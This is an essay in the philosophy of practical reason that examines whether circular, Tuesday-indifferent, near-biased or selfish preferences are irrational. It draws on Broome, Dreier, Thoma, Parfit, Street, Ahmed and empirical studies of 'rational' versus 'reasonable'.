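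Baccelli and Mongin point out that "makes it rational to have a preference" is ambiguous. It could mean only that the preference makes sense given what else the person wants, as the guest's choice of the small apple makes sense given that he wants to be polite. Or it could mean that politeness is itself worth caring about. A Humean can accept the weaker meaning, but it would also excuse the stamp collector if she happened to care which stamp she was turning down. Ruling out her excuse whatever she cares about requires the stronger meaning, which involves judging ends.

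### Asking Maurice

James Dreier, who wanted to save moderate Humeanism, proposed finding out what Maurice actually cares about. Nobody could offer Maurice a choice between mountaineering and Hr, because once mountaineering is available, staying at home is Hm. But he can still consider which he would prefer. If he would rather be at home having turned down Rome than be up a mountain, the alternatives matter to him, and his preferences are coherent. If he says that an evening at home is the same either way, or that he had never noticed the circle, he is irrational after all. As Dreier says in a passage that Baccelli and Mongin quote, showing that an unusual preference would make sense of someone's choices doesn't show that the person has it.

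This test does not require anyone to decide whether looking like a coward matters. It depends only on whether it matters to Maurice.

One of Mamou's two counterexamples is Mauricette, who has the same three preferences as Maurice but for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. She prefers home to Rome because being in Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. But she has no reason to prefer Hr to mountaineering, since she likes skiing more than staying at home. She therefore fails Dreier's test, so passing it can't be necessary for being rational.

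Alanis is like Mauricette, except that she also prefers Hr to mountaineering, because she enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome even more than skiing. She passes the test, but her circle makes sense because of her homesickness in Rome, as Mauricette's does, and not because of this extra preference. So Mamou concludes that passing the test isn't sufficient either.

These cases show that Dreier asked about the wrong pair, but they leave his basic idea mostly intact. For Mauricette, we should divide the outcome of going to Rome rather than the outcome of staying home. She ranks Rome first when she might have gone mountaineering, followed by mountaineering, home, and finally Rome when she might have stayed at home. That order is consistent, and we can discover it by asking her what she cares about, just as Dreier proposed for Maurice.

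Mamou considers a repair along these lines and finds it too demanding, since people would have to check every preference that might depend on the alternatives. The number of comparisons does grow quickly. Three holidays offered in pairs give six labelled outcomes and fifteen pairs of outcomes to compare, only three of which could be real choices. Ten holidays give 4,005 pairs, of which 45 could be real choices. But people don't need to make all these comparisons to be rational. Someone whose preferences seem to run in a circle only needs to care about some feature of the outcomes that breaks the circle, and Mauricette could explain hers in a sentence.

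A drawback of Dreier's approach is that nobody can show that Maurice is incoherent just by watching him choose, because some further preference would always make sense of his choices. Broome concluded that moderate Humeans can't rule out any pattern of preferences between options that people could actually face, and he seems to be right. They can still rule out some combinations of those preferences with preferences about imaginary pairs of options. A Humean who thinks of preferences as states of mind, as Hubin does, can accept this, but an economist who thinks of them as nothing more than choices can't.

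In practice, it can also be hard to find out whether people distinguish between outcomes in the way a theorist supposes, a problem noted by Baccelli and Mongin, who think Dreier's approach is better than Broome's. Maurice, for example, might invent his fear of looking like a coward after someone points out that his preferences are circular, and sincerely believe in it.

### Is the description a separate question?

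Mamou's own reply to Broome is that decision theorists always assume that the description of a problem already includes everything the agent cares about. In a textbook bet on the colour of a ball, for example, the outcomes are sums of money, but if the bettor likes some colours more than others, the outcomes should include the colour too. Likewise, Maurice can't claim both that "home" is a complete description and that Hr and Hm are. He is irrational if the three-outcome description is complete, but not if the four-outcome description is. Decision theory has no rule for choosing between descriptions, and moderate Humeanism, as Mamou understands it, is a view about what is rational once the description is settled. So Humeans neither accept nor reject Broome's restrictions, and step 6 is false.

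Mamou applies the same idea to an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, in which people choose between programmes to fight a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Most prefer saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But when the certain option is described as 400 people dying, most prefer the gamble. Researchers usually call this inconsistent, because the two certain options are the same. Mamou replies that they are the same only if people care about nothing but how many live and die.

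This is a fair account of what the axioms cover, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because somebody still has to decide which description of Maurice's holiday is right. If the right description includes whatever Maurice cares about, this is Dreier's proposal again. If it includes only what is worth caring about, Broome was right that coherence depends on a judgment about ends. Mamou admits that an argument against the Humean view could still succeed at the earlier stage of choosing the description.

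Redescription is limited, though, because people have to apply it consistently. In Allais's puzzle, many people choose $2,400 for certain over a draw from 100 tickets, but reverse their choice when the 66 tickets that pay $2,400 under both options pay nothing instead. A common defence of this reversal is that getting nothing hurts more if you turned down a certain $2,400, so "nothing, with regret" is a different outcome from plain "nothing".

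Baccelli and Mongin object that this counts regret for one ticket and ignores the others. Suppose regret is the gap between what your option paid and what the other would have paid on the same ticket. In the first choice, people who take the certain money feel a small regret if one of the 33 tickets worth $2,500 comes up. People who take the draw feel a large regret if the losing ticket comes up. The other 66 tickets cause no regret. The regrets in the second choice are the same, ticket by ticket. Someone who wants to avoid the largest possible regret will therefore choose the same way both times, so regret doesn't explain the switch.

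Disappointment, which compares what you got with what else your chosen option could have given you, does explain it. But the theory of disappointment that Baccelli and Mongin consider violates the axiom that the redescription was supposed to save. So a Humean can reject some redescriptions without judging anyone's ends, by requiring people to apply them consistently. The redescriptions for Maurice and the polite guest still pass this test.

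### Why not go round in circles?

Suppose Maurice doesn't care about the alternatives, and his preferences are still circular. The money pump is supposed to show that this is irrational. Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the money pump shows much less.

Her main example is a choice between three apartments at the same rent.

| Apartment | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
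| A | 40 m² | Garden | 5 minutes |
| B | 70 m² | Skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |
| C | 100 m² | Brick wall | 30 minutes |

Someone might prefer apartment B to apartment A for its size and view, C to B for its size and commute, and A to C for its view and commute. An agency lets her swap A for B and B for C, then charges her $25 to go back to A. She has paid $25 for an apartment she could have had for nothing, which looks foolish.

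Thoma asks what standard makes it foolish. Decision theorists usually judge choices by the person's preferences between complete outcomes. By that standard, ending up with A minus $25 is no worse than ending up with C. Of the four outcomes A, B, C and A minus $25, she prefers two to C and two to A minus $25. Whichever she picks, she would rather have had something else, yet living in C is not foolish.

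Some philosophers reply that circular preferences are faulty because, whatever you choose, you prefer another outcome. Thoma answers that always choosing an outcome to which you prefer no other makes sense for people whose preferences aren't circular, because it gives them what they most prefer. We can't assume that everybody should follow this rule in order to prove that nobody should have circular preferences.

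She thinks the real standard is a person's simpler desires, such as wanting space, a nice view, a short commute and money. These easily explain the loss, because paying $25 to return to A gets the person no more space, no better view and no shorter commute than taking A at the start, and leaves them with less money.

But if simpler desires are the standard, she can protect herself without giving up her circular preferences. She can turn down the last swap even though she prefers A minus $25 to C, or she can change her preference long enough to avoid the trap. Thoma argues that neither response goes against her desires for space, a view, a short commute and money, which often don't determine a single ranking of the apartments. Both responses would go against a desire to be disposed to choose the same way at different times and in different situations. People who want that stability have a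 reason not to have circular preferences, but others may not. Thoma reaches a similar conclusion about the requirement, closely related to Independence, that distinguishes expected utility theory from its rivals.

If she is right, even coherence is good advice only for people with a certain end. That fits well with the Humean view that all practical advice depends on what people want, but it leaves Humeans with less to criticise. A man who repeatedly pays the travel agent is wasting money he wants, but a man with the same circular preferences who sees the trap and keeps his money may be doing nothing wrong.

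Many people want stability, if only because it is hard to make plans with someone whose choices depend on the order of the questions. But wanting it for that reason makes it an instrumental end, and a person with few plans and no one to share them with might not need much of it.

### Does a Humean have a utility function?

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood objects to the Humean version of decision theory on different grounds. On that version, a rational person maximises expected utility, and utility measures the strength of her preferences. He argues that no ordinary state of mind called a preference can play this role.

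Preferring one thing to another could mean liking it more. But people often like something in one way and dislike it in another. A 600-page work of philosophy might attract you because it would be illuminating and put you off because it would be exhausting. These mixed feelings aren't irrational, and they don't add up to a ranking.

Preferring could also mean choosing, or being committed to choosing if the occasion arises. For this meaning, Wedgwood uses Broome's case of a choice between a career in the army and one in the church. Someone may reasonably regard both as acceptable and neither as better. If she is then also offered the same army career with $500 more in salary, the original army career is no longer acceptable, because a better version is available, but the church still is. So she now chooses the church over the original army career, although she didn't before. A utility function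 can't represent this, because it gives each option a number that stays the same whatever else is available.

One could use Maurice's escape again and say that the army career with a better-paid version available is a different option from the army career without one. Wedgwood argues that although this escape lets Maurice avoid the circle, it prevents anyone from using von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to show that he has a utility function. The theorem assigns a number to an outcome by placing that same outcome in many different lotteries. If each outcome belongs to only one set of alternatives, most of those lotteries can't exist, and the proof fails.

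A Humean who agrees with Dreier might reply that if Maurice can compare mountaineering with Hr, although nobody could offer him that choice, perhaps he can also compare lotteries that nobody could offer him. But Wedgwood points out that these theorems require preferences over infinitely many options, and that nobody with a finite mind has so many. The usual response is to require only that a person's actual preferences could be extended to all the other options without contradiction. That is more reasonable, but it generally gives the person many possible utility functions and no single correct one.

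Finally, preferring A to B could mean judging that A is better. If it means expecting more goodness from A than from B, such preferences will satisfy the coherence axioms. But Wedgwood argues that the person is then choosing according to her beliefs about what is good, and her utility function plays no further role. This is a version of the value-based view.

This argument works only if there is no fourth possibility, but the definition of a preference as an overall comparative evaluation seems to describe one. Wedgwood doubts that such an evaluation differs from a judgment about what is better, but it seems that it can. Ben can care more about his sports ground than about Ann's nature reserve, after considering everything that matters to him, without believing that a sports ground is the better thing to have. And if Wedgwood is right, it follows only that Humeans can't measure preferences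 with a utility function, since a person can have ultimate ends without having numbers for them.

### Ultimate desires that don't fit together

Besides overall preferences, people have many separate desires, and these can conflict without being incoherent. If two strangers are drowning and you can save only one, you should want to save each of them. Wanting two things that can't both happen usually isn't a mistake, unlike believing two things that can't both be true. Coherence becomes an issue only when you weigh the two desires and form an overall preference.

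Even then, it may be wrong to explain incoherence by the harm it does. Suppose that Maurice prefers sailing to home, Rome and mountaineering, and that he can always go sailing. His circular ranking of the other three never affects what he does, and the travel agent can't make money from it. Many people would still say that something is wrong with the ranking. If they are right, Thoma's account leaves something out. She could answer that the ranking seems wrong only because we are used to cases in which such rankings cause trouble. This is hard to settle, because when the ranking is harmless we have only the intuition to go on.

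Ultimate desires can also conflict with beliefs about what is worth wanting. Suppose Ben becomes convinced that nobody has any reason to care about sport for its own sake, but he goes on caring about it just as much. His belief and his desire seem incoherent together. We can say this without knowing whether his belief is true, and so can a Humean who thinks there are no reasons for or against caring about anything for its own sake. But there would be no incoherence if Ben had never formed the belief. He could remove it either by losing interest in sport or by deciding that sport is worth caring about after all, and coherence gives him no reason to do one instead of the other.

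## The man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays

Ben was open to criticism because his desire clashed with one of his own beliefs. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man whose desires don't clash with anything he believes, and argued that he is irrational anyway. The man is a hedonist in the sense that he cares greatly about how pleasant or painful his experiences will be. He cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Parfit (1995) explained in an interview that this man would choose great agony on Tuesday of next week over mild pain on Monday or Wednesday.

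The man doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday, though when a Tuesday arrives he minds pain as much as anyone does. Philosophers call this attitude Future Tuesday Indifference. No false belief explains it. He knows that agony on a Tuesday will hurt as much as it would on any other day, that he will be the one who feels it, and that Tuesday is just part of a calendar. He isn't doing penance or trying to toughen himself.

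On any given day his preferences are also coherent. If he ranks his possible futures by how much pain they contain on days other than Tuesday, his preferences can't run in a circle, and he can rank lotteries by the expected pain on those days. So the claim about criticism implies that his preference for the agony is not irrational.

Parfit argues that the man's preference is irrational because he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason. The agony will be much worse, which is a reason not to prefer it, and the fact that it will be on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. Hume's point that desires can't be false doesn't answer this argument, because Parfit doesn't claim that the man's beliefs or desires are false.

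### Reasons that come from the pain itself

The argument relies on the value-based view. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit defends this view against desire-based theories such as the Humean view, on which all of a person's reasons come from their desires. The two kinds of theory often support the same actions, because people mostly want things worth having. Parfit thinks this overlap is one reason so many people have accepted desire-based theories.

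The theories disagree more deeply about reasons for wanting things. Suppose you are in pain and a friend wants your pain to end. Some of the friend's reasons are about the pain, which is bad in itself and keeps you from enjoying life. Others are about the friend's desire, such as the fact that you might find the friend's sympathy comforting. Hubin's Amelia had a reason of this second kind to stop wanting a healthy relationship with her mother, because she would be better off without that desire.

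Parfit argues that a desire-based theory cannot include the simplest of these reasons, that the pain is bad in itself. On such a theory, any reason to want something must come from some desire. If the friend wants your pain to end for its own sake, the only desire that could supply the reason is that same desire. But wanting something can't be a reason to want it. So the theory implies that what pain is like gives nobody a reason to want it to end for its own sake, whether the pain is their own or someone else's.

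A Humean might object that the Tuesday man will desperately want the agony to stop once it starts, and that this gives him a reason to avoid it. Parfit replies that desire-based theories count only present desires, including those the person would now have after thinking about the facts. A Humean could change the theory to count future desires as well. But the man doesn't care now about what he will want on Tuesday, so the changed theory would require him to care about something whether he wants to or not, which is close to what Humeans deny.

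On Parfit's value-based view, the painfulness of an ordeal is itself the reason to want to avoid it. Calling the ordeal bad is a way of saying that it has features like this, and its badness isn't an extra property that provides the reason. This makes the view less mysterious than it may sound, but Parfit also thinks the idea of a reason is too basic to explain in other terms. A Humean who asks why an ordeal's painfulness counts in favour of wanting to avoid it, and its falling on a Tuesday doesn't count against it, won't get an answer that avoids the idea of a reason.

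Parfit did not think every odd desire was irrational. He loved cold showers, which other people hate, and thought neither attitude was irrational. He even defended a whim imagined by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, the desire for there to be parsley on the moon. He objects only when people know how bad two pains will be and then choose between them on some irrelevant ground. This also answers Hubin's suggestion that people who want the wrong things might be mistaken without being irrational, like people misled by their evidence. The Tuesday man isn't missing any evidence about his pain, and Parfit holds that when people know the relevant facts, it is most rational for them to want what they have most reason to want.

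### At war or at peace on Tuesdays

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that the man looks much less irrational once we imagine him in detail. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes two ways Street fills in the story.

In one version of the case, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he schedules an agonising operation for Tuesday, to spare himself some lesser pain later in the week. When Tuesday comes, he is horrified and tries to cancel it. It is almost as if somebody else took over his body once a week. We may want to condemn what he does on Monday, but perhaps for the same reason we would condemn cruelty to another person. It is less clear that his preferences on Monday are irrational.

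In the other version, he doesn't care about Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that, perhaps because of some strange evolutionary history, he becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk walking calmly over hot coals. He feels the pain but it doesn't trouble him, so he sensibly schedules his operations for Tuesdays.

Chappell objects that Indy's indifference to pain isn't based on the day being Tuesday as such. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. So his preference may depend on what the pain will be like for him. Many people would schedule their operations the same way if pain didn't bother them one day a week.

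To test for real indifference to Tuesdays, Chappell offers a choice between two sessions in an experience machine, which can produce any experience:

1. On Tuesday, the machine will make him feel intense suffering exactly as he would on any other day, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday.
2. On Wednesday, the machine will make him suffer moderately.

A man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays will choose the intense suffering. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays and is just good at avoiding it. If he chooses the intense suffering, his detachment no longer explains his choice, and Chappell thinks he is as irrational as Parfit said.

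This is a good reply to the story about Indy. Street's version seemed reasonable because it removed the suffering, and Chappell puts the suffering back. The machine also avoids most of the conflict between what the man wants on Monday and what he wants on Tuesday. He wants the suffering to stop only because he has the date wrong, and he would go back to not caring if he knew the date, so his considered preference is the same all week.

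But Chappell doesn't show that the man is making a mistake. Chappell ends by remarking that Future Tuesday Indifference seems "(intuitively) as irrational as ever", and Street can accept that it seems so. She could say that readers who imagine the machine are imagining their own horror of the suffering, much as Hume thought people mistake their calm passions for reason. So the reply restores an intuition that Street had tried to explain away. That intuition deserves some weight, since it survives even when we stipulate that the man knows everything about what he is choosing.

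### A coherent Caligula

Street could also accept that the man who chooses the intense suffering is not irrational, however strange he seems. She takes this approach to a much nastier case, the philosopher Allan Gibbard's imagined "ideally coherent Caligula", who aims to make other people suffer. He makes no factual mistakes, reasons perfectly, and has no other values that count against torture. Other coherent characters with strange aims include Rawls's man who counts blades of grass and a man who cares only about clasping his hands.

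On Street's theory, what a person has reason to do follows entirely from their own values and the facts. (Philosophers call this Humean constructivism, because people in a sense construct their reasons from what they already value.) It follows that Caligula has reason to torture people, and Street accepts this. She concludes that what matters depends on the values a creature starts with, which could have been different, and that pure reason doesn't supply any values that every creature must share. Walden contrasts her view with that of Kantians such as Korsgaard, who think that practical reason itself gives everyone some reasons, whatever their attitudes. For Humeans, if nothing in your attitudes counts against some pain, there is no ground for saying that you have a reason to avoid it.

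Many philosophers think that a theory on which Caligula has reason to torture people must be false. Street replies that real people almost never meet the conditions, because a human torturer nearly always has some values or false beliefs that count against the torture. She adds that the conclusion might seem less shocking if we could imagine, in full and vivid detail, a creature that did meet them. She also argues that Caligula's reason to torture people doesn't give anyone else a reason to let him, and that the rest of us have excellent reasons to lock him up.

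These replies make the conclusion easier to accept, but a critic can grant all of them and still object that the suffering of Caligula's victims is a reason for Caligula to stop, whatever he cares about. Hubin's remarks about the committed Nazi are similar to Street's, and neither philosopher answers this objection, because they don't think such reasons exist.

Street also argues that people who believe in such reasons should doubt that they know what those reasons are. Caligula, the grass-counter and the hand-clasper each have coherent values and no way to discover, by reasoning from those values, that they are wrong. If there is one true standard, independent of what anyone values, then having the right values would seem to take unlikely luck, and we should expect ours to be wrong.

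The usual reply is that we assign equal odds to lottery tickets because of what we know about the draw, and we have no similar reason to assign equal odds to every set of values. We can therefore think "agony is bad on every day" much more likely than "agony is bad except on Tuesdays". This seems right, but we make that judgment using our own sense of what matters, and Caligula could do the same with his. The value-based view has to accept the uncomfortable but not contradictory result that two perfect reasoners could each be confident of their values, that only one of them could be right, and that no further argument need convince the other.

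### Soon, later and already over

Almost everyone has a milder version of the Tuesday man's attitude, because they care more about the near future than the distant future. Parfit (1984) notes that Jeremy Bentham counted how soon a pleasure will come as part of its value, separately from how likely it is. The philosopher C. I. Lewis thought favoring the near future was too clearly irrational to be worth discussing.

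Parfit applied the same argument to this bias as to Tuesdays. If postponing an ordeal will make it worse, that is a reason not to postpone it, since the delay won't make it any less painful or any less yours. Still, he thought the common bias was easier to defend than some imaginary ones. Consider a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now. It is hard to see why a pain should matter half as much because it comes after the twelve-month mark. Similarly, many people care more about their own community than about strangers, but it would be bizarre to care deeply about flood victims up to a mile from one's house and hardly at all about those just beyond it.

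People also care less about pain that is over. In another of Parfit's cases, you wake up in hospital with no memory of the last day. A nurse tells you that you either had a ten-hour operation yesterday, which a drug made you forget, or will have a one-hour operation later today, both without anaesthetic. Most people hope they have already had the ten-hour operation, although that means more pain in their life as a whole.

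Many philosophers think this future-bias is obviously rational and near-bias is irrational. These opinions are hard to defend together, because the natural objection to near-bias, that the timing of a pain makes no difference to how bad it is, applies equally to past pains. Being unable to change the past doesn't seem to justify ignoring it, since someone who knew they would certainly be tortured this afternoon couldn't change that either, and would still dread it. *Future bias in action* reports experiments in which participants remained substantially future-biased even when they imagined being able to affect their past, and endorsed the bias as correct.

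Phillips (2021), in *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, tries to escape the problem by arguing that future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational. The argument is roughly this:

1. A preference between two experiences is open to rational evaluation only if the person could form an adequate picture of both and compare them on that basis.
2. An adequate picture of a past pain has to represent it as past, since that is why the future-biased person prefers it.
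3. It also has to represent how much the pain hurts, which means imagining it from the inside, as happening now.
4. Nobody can represent the same pain as past and as happening now in a single coherent picture.

Phillips tests this with a case in which a magician offers you either a wonderful holiday in your past or a merely pleasant one in your future. If you compare the two possible lives as whole sequences of events, the one with the wonderful holiday seems better, but you ignore which holiday is past. If you instead imagine that you are at a point after the wonderful holiday, you are likely to compare a holiday you can look forward to with a faded memory of one, even though the magician offered you the experience rather than the memory.

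The weak point is the demand for a single picture. The hospital patient can imagine what an hour of the operation is like and separately consider that ten such hours may already be over. People routinely combine thoughts this way. Phillips replies to this kind of switching that the picture of the pain as present is not a picture of it as past. That is true, but it isn't clear why the comparison can't use both thoughts. Phillips also allows that rejecting the conditions on adequate pictures may be the best response.

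The argument may also prove too much. To grasp how bad his agony will be, the Tuesday man would have to represent it as happening now, while also representing it as lying on a future Tuesday. If this makes future-bias immune to evaluation, it seems to make his preference immune too. Phillips suggests preserving the criticism of near-bias by defining near-bias in terms of actions. On this definition, a near-biased person acts to get the smaller but earlier good because it is earlier. Nobody can act to move a pain into the past. But the Tuesday man can schedule his operations, so the same move would leave his preference open to criticism despite Phillips's argument.

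### When impatience costs Alice something

Phillips adds that near-biased people can be exploited, as people with circular preferences can be by a money pump. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, shows that this is true of only some near-biased people.

Ahmed considers people who care less about their own later well-being even when they are certain to get it. He sets aside ordinary reasons for wanting money sooner, such as earning interest, expecting to be richer later, or fearing that one will die first. In his example, Alice on Monday values one unit of well-being on Thursday as much as 0.8 units on Wednesday. By Tuesday, when both days are closer, she values that same Thursday unit only as much as 0.2 units on Wednesday.

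Alice expects 60 units on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she gives up 20 of Wednesday's units for 30 more on Thursday, which leaves her with 40 and 90. On Tuesday she gives up 40 of Thursday's units for 10 more on Wednesday, which leaves her with 50 and 50. She has lost 10 units on each day through trades she was glad to make. Foreseeing Tuesday's trade doesn't help her, because if she refused Monday's trade, she would still accept Tuesday's and end up with 70 and 20, which on Monday she likes less than 50 and 50.

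Alice can be exploited because a one-day delay matters a lot to her when it is about to begin and much less when it is further off. A person whose concern always falls by the same proportion over a delay of a given length, however far away the delay is, can't be exploited in this way, but she may still be wildly impatient. If her concern halves with each day of delay, she would choose 1,000 units of pain in ten days over one unit today, because after ten halvings the 1,000 units count for slightly less than one. By Parfit's standard, she is still ignoring a huge reason.

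Ahmed's main target is a justification for near-bias that Parfit proposed. Over time people lose memories and change in character, so your distant future self has fewer psychological connections with you now, and perhaps you can rationally care less about that person. This justification avoids drawing an arbitrary line at Tuesday or a year from now. But different connections fade at different speeds. Suppose half of a person's memories and a fifth of her character traits disappear each day, and both count equally. After a while most of the remaining connections are character traits, so the total falls more slowly. If her concern follows the connections, she values well-being two days away at 68 percent of well-being one day away, but well-being three days away at 72 percent of well-being two days away. She therefore has the same problem as Alice, because a day's delay matters more to her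 in the near future than later on.

She could avoid exploitation by becoming more patient at the right rate as she gets older, but Ahmed sees no reason why the date should affect how much she cares about next week. Ahmed cautiously concludes that being exploitable in this way is grounds for calling her attitude irrational, and that it certainly defeats some of her own purposes.

### What each charge requires

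A trader can exploit the Tuesday man too, provided the man starts to care about Tuesday's pain when Tuesday arrives, as Parfit originally supposed. Suppose the man expects 10 units of pain on each of two days.

| Stage | Pain on Tuesday | Pain on Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 10 | 10 |
| After a trade on Monday | 15 | 9 |
| After a trade early on Tuesday | 11 | 11 |

On Monday he ignores Tuesday's pain, so he accepts 5 more units on Tuesday to avoid 1 on Wednesday. Early on Tuesday he cares about both days equally, so he accepts 2 more units on Wednesday to avoid 4 on Tuesday. Together the trades leave him with one more unit of pain on each day than if he had made neither. Even if he foresees this, he will still make Monday's trade, because without it he would end up with 12 units on Wednesday instead of 11. He can protect himself only by finding a way to prevent himself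 from making the second trade.

A Humean can criticise him for this without saying which pains matter, since the trades leave him worse off by both his Monday and his Tuesday standards. He could meet the criticism by starting to care about future Tuesdays, but he could equally well stop caring about Tuesday's pain on Tuesday. He would then refuse the second trade and keep his 15 and 9, which he would consider an improvement. Chappell's man, who keeps the same preference all week when he knows the date, is already safe from the trader.

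Parfit's charge is that the distinction is arbitrary, and it applies equally to the man who is safe from exploitation. Anyone who makes this charge needs a view about which differences between pains are reasons to care less about them. A person whose concern for her future depends on how psychologically connected she is to it has a reason for the distinctions she draws, but she can still be exploited.

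Some philosophers have hoped to show that the man's indifference is arbitrary by appealing to coherence alone. On this approach, a set of desires is more coherent when general desires explain and support the particular ones, so a man who cares about pain on six days of the week would have a more unified set if he cared about it on all seven. Michael Smith took a similar approach in *The Moral Problem*. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) now thinks his earlier account of what makes intrinsic desires open to criticism was wrong, and he looks for a better one in the nature of agency.

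If the man should extend his concern from six days to seven for the sake of unity, it is hard to know where he should stop. Perhaps he should also extend it from himself to everyone else, and from pain to every other feeling. Being indifferent to all pain would also be as uniform as caring about all of it. We can say that he should extend his concern to Tuesdays, rather than give it up on the other days, only if we say that pain is worth caring about.

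## The person who keeps all the money: what people mean by "irrational"

In the dictator game, which economists use to study generosity, player A receives $10 and decides how much to give to player B, an anonymous stranger who has to accept whatever A offers. If A cares only about how much money he takes home, he keeps all $10, because giving any away would leave him with less.

The keeper makes no mistake in pursuing his end. B can't retaliate, and we can stipulate that nobody else will find out and that the keeper won't feel guilty. But many people find something wrong with him. Some would call him irrational, and others selfish but perfectly rational. They may disagree about what he has reason to do, or just use "irrational" differently.

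### "Rational" and "reasonable" in ordinary use

In *Folk standards of sound judgment* (2020), Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues asked 239 people online for the first three words that came to mind for people who behave rationally, and for people who behave reasonably. Each word was among the most common descriptions of the other kind of person, and participants thought of both kinds as calm, thoughtful and intelligent. But they more often described rational people as logical, analytical and unemotional, and reasonable people as honest, kind and fair. In a second study, participants expected a rational person to search all the options for the best one, and a reasonable person to settle for one that was good enough.

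The researchers also listed the 100 nouns that most often followed each adjective in over five billion words of online news, and did much the same with other texts. Coders who didn't know the hypothesis marked which nouns were about an individual's own attributes or benefits, such as "self", and which were about other people or an uncertain future, such as "precaution". A noun could be marked as both.

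| Texts | About the individual, with "rational" | About the individual, with "reasonable" | About context, with "rational" | About context, with "reasonable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online news | 33% | 6% | 4% | 40% |
| American soap operas | 36% | 23% | 10% | 28% |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 89% | 38% | 43% | 72% |
| Spanish, Portuguese and Russian texts | 45–70% | 15–18% | 5–14% | 43–56% |

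The gap between 36 and 23 percent in the soap operas may be due to chance, but the other gaps are too large for that. News writers were also 3.84 times more likely to put "a" before a reasonable decision or action than before a rational one. This suggests people think several options can be reasonable but usually only one is rational.

These are only tendencies. Kleszcz (2021) points out that dictionaries sometimes treat the two words as interchangeable, and the *Oxford English Dictionary* gives "reasonable" as one meaning of "rational". So someone who calls the keeper irrational may mean the same thing as someone who calls him unreasonable.

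### What people expect a rational player to do

Grossmann and colleagues then asked 1,741 people about the dictator game in three experiments. On average, participants expected a reasonable player A to give 7 to 20 percent more than a rational one. The amounts they said they themselves would give fell in between.

The two words had a much smaller effect on people's own choices. In another experiment, 1,116 people recalled an occasion when somebody had acted rationally or reasonably, and then said how much of the $10 they would give. Those who had recalled a reasonable action offered $4.28 on average, compared with $3.96 for those who had recalled a rational one. About 10 percent of the first group and 14 percent of the second would have given nothing, but even in the second group, 65 percent would have given at least half.

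The researchers found a similar pattern in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Of 387 participants, 303 expected a reasonable player to cooperate, but only 190 expected a rational player to. That is still about half, even though a player who cares only about his own winnings should defect in a single game.

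Being reasonable isn't the same as being nice, either. If A cooperated in the first round and B defected, participants thought it more rational and more reasonable for A to defect in the second round than to cooperate again, though they didn't think defecting was kind. If A defected in the first round and B cooperated, they thought either choice was rational for A in the second round, but only cooperating was reasonable. When participants chose representatives for a dispute or negotiation, they tended to prefer a rational person for themselves and a reasonable one for the other side.

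Most of these participants were North American, so the researchers repeated the word task and the dictator game with about 610 people in Pakistan, including bank staff in Islamabad, street merchants, and villagers who live mainly by barter. Participants there again expected a reasonable person to give more than a rational one. The difference was clear among the merchants and villagers, but smaller among the bank staff, where it may have been due to chance. Experts in law and economics helped choose the Urdu words, so the results may partly reflect a distinction those experts draw.

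Later work mostly supports the distinction. *The reasonable, the rational, and the good*, a preprint, reports four studies with 2,130 English speakers in Western countries and 697 Mandarin speakers in China. Participants regarded both rationality and reasonableness as sound judgment, but preferred rational people for roles with well-defined tasks and reasonable people for roles that call for interpretation. The wording also affected whether participants sorted objects by a rule or by overall similarity, so the difference between the words isn't only about generosity. *Metajudgment*, a review by Grossmann and Eibach (2024), concludes that these standards are largely consistent across cultures and that the same person uses different ones in different situations. Both reviewers also worked on the original study.

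Grossmann, in *The reasonable irrationality principle*, infers that people often prefer being reasonable even when it means being less rational. That may be true in the everyday sense of "rational", since participants also thought of rational people as more selfish. But people who share the $10 needn't be irrational in the decision theorist's sense. If they want B to have a fair share, sharing gets them what they want. The experiments show that many people associate rationality with self-interest, which decision theory doesn't do.

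### Sibley's commission

The philosopher W. M. Sibley had already separated the two words in a short 1953 article, which Xavier (2025) translated into Portuguese in *O racional versus o razoável*. In Sibley's example, two people have an equally strong claim to some money, perhaps a commission on a sale they both worked on. One of them can keep it all and does, knowing exactly what he is doing. Sibley would call this man selfish, morally wrong and unreasonable. He would call the man irrational, in the sense of foolish, only if the man had miscalculated and harmed his own interests, or if he really wanted to treat people fairly and later regretted what he did.

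For Sibley, being rational means understanding your ends and what they involve, choosing the one you really prefer when they conflict, taking effective means, and sticking to your decision. A rational egoist pays attention to other people's interests because they affect how well his plans work. A reasonable person lets those interests count for their own sake, and is willing to justify his actions by a principle everyone involved could appeal to.

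Sibley thought it was hopeless to derive reasonableness from rationality, as he believed Kant had tried to do. Someone who already wants to be reasonable can use reason to find out what that requires. But an egoist can't get that desire from reason, and can only learn from it that he should be reasonable when he has to be. Sibley therefore accepted the Humean view that the keeper's end isn't irrational, but could still call him unreasonable.

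The political philosopher John Rawls later took up Sibley's distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* says that Rawls wanted his theory of justice to combine all the conditions we would, on reflection, recognise as reasonable in how we treat one another. To do this, he imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Someone who had to set the rule for dividing the $10 before knowing whether he would be A or B might well choose equal shares out of pure self-interest. But the keeper already knows he is A. A reasonable person would be willing to set that knowledge aside, and the keeper's desire for money does not make him willing to.

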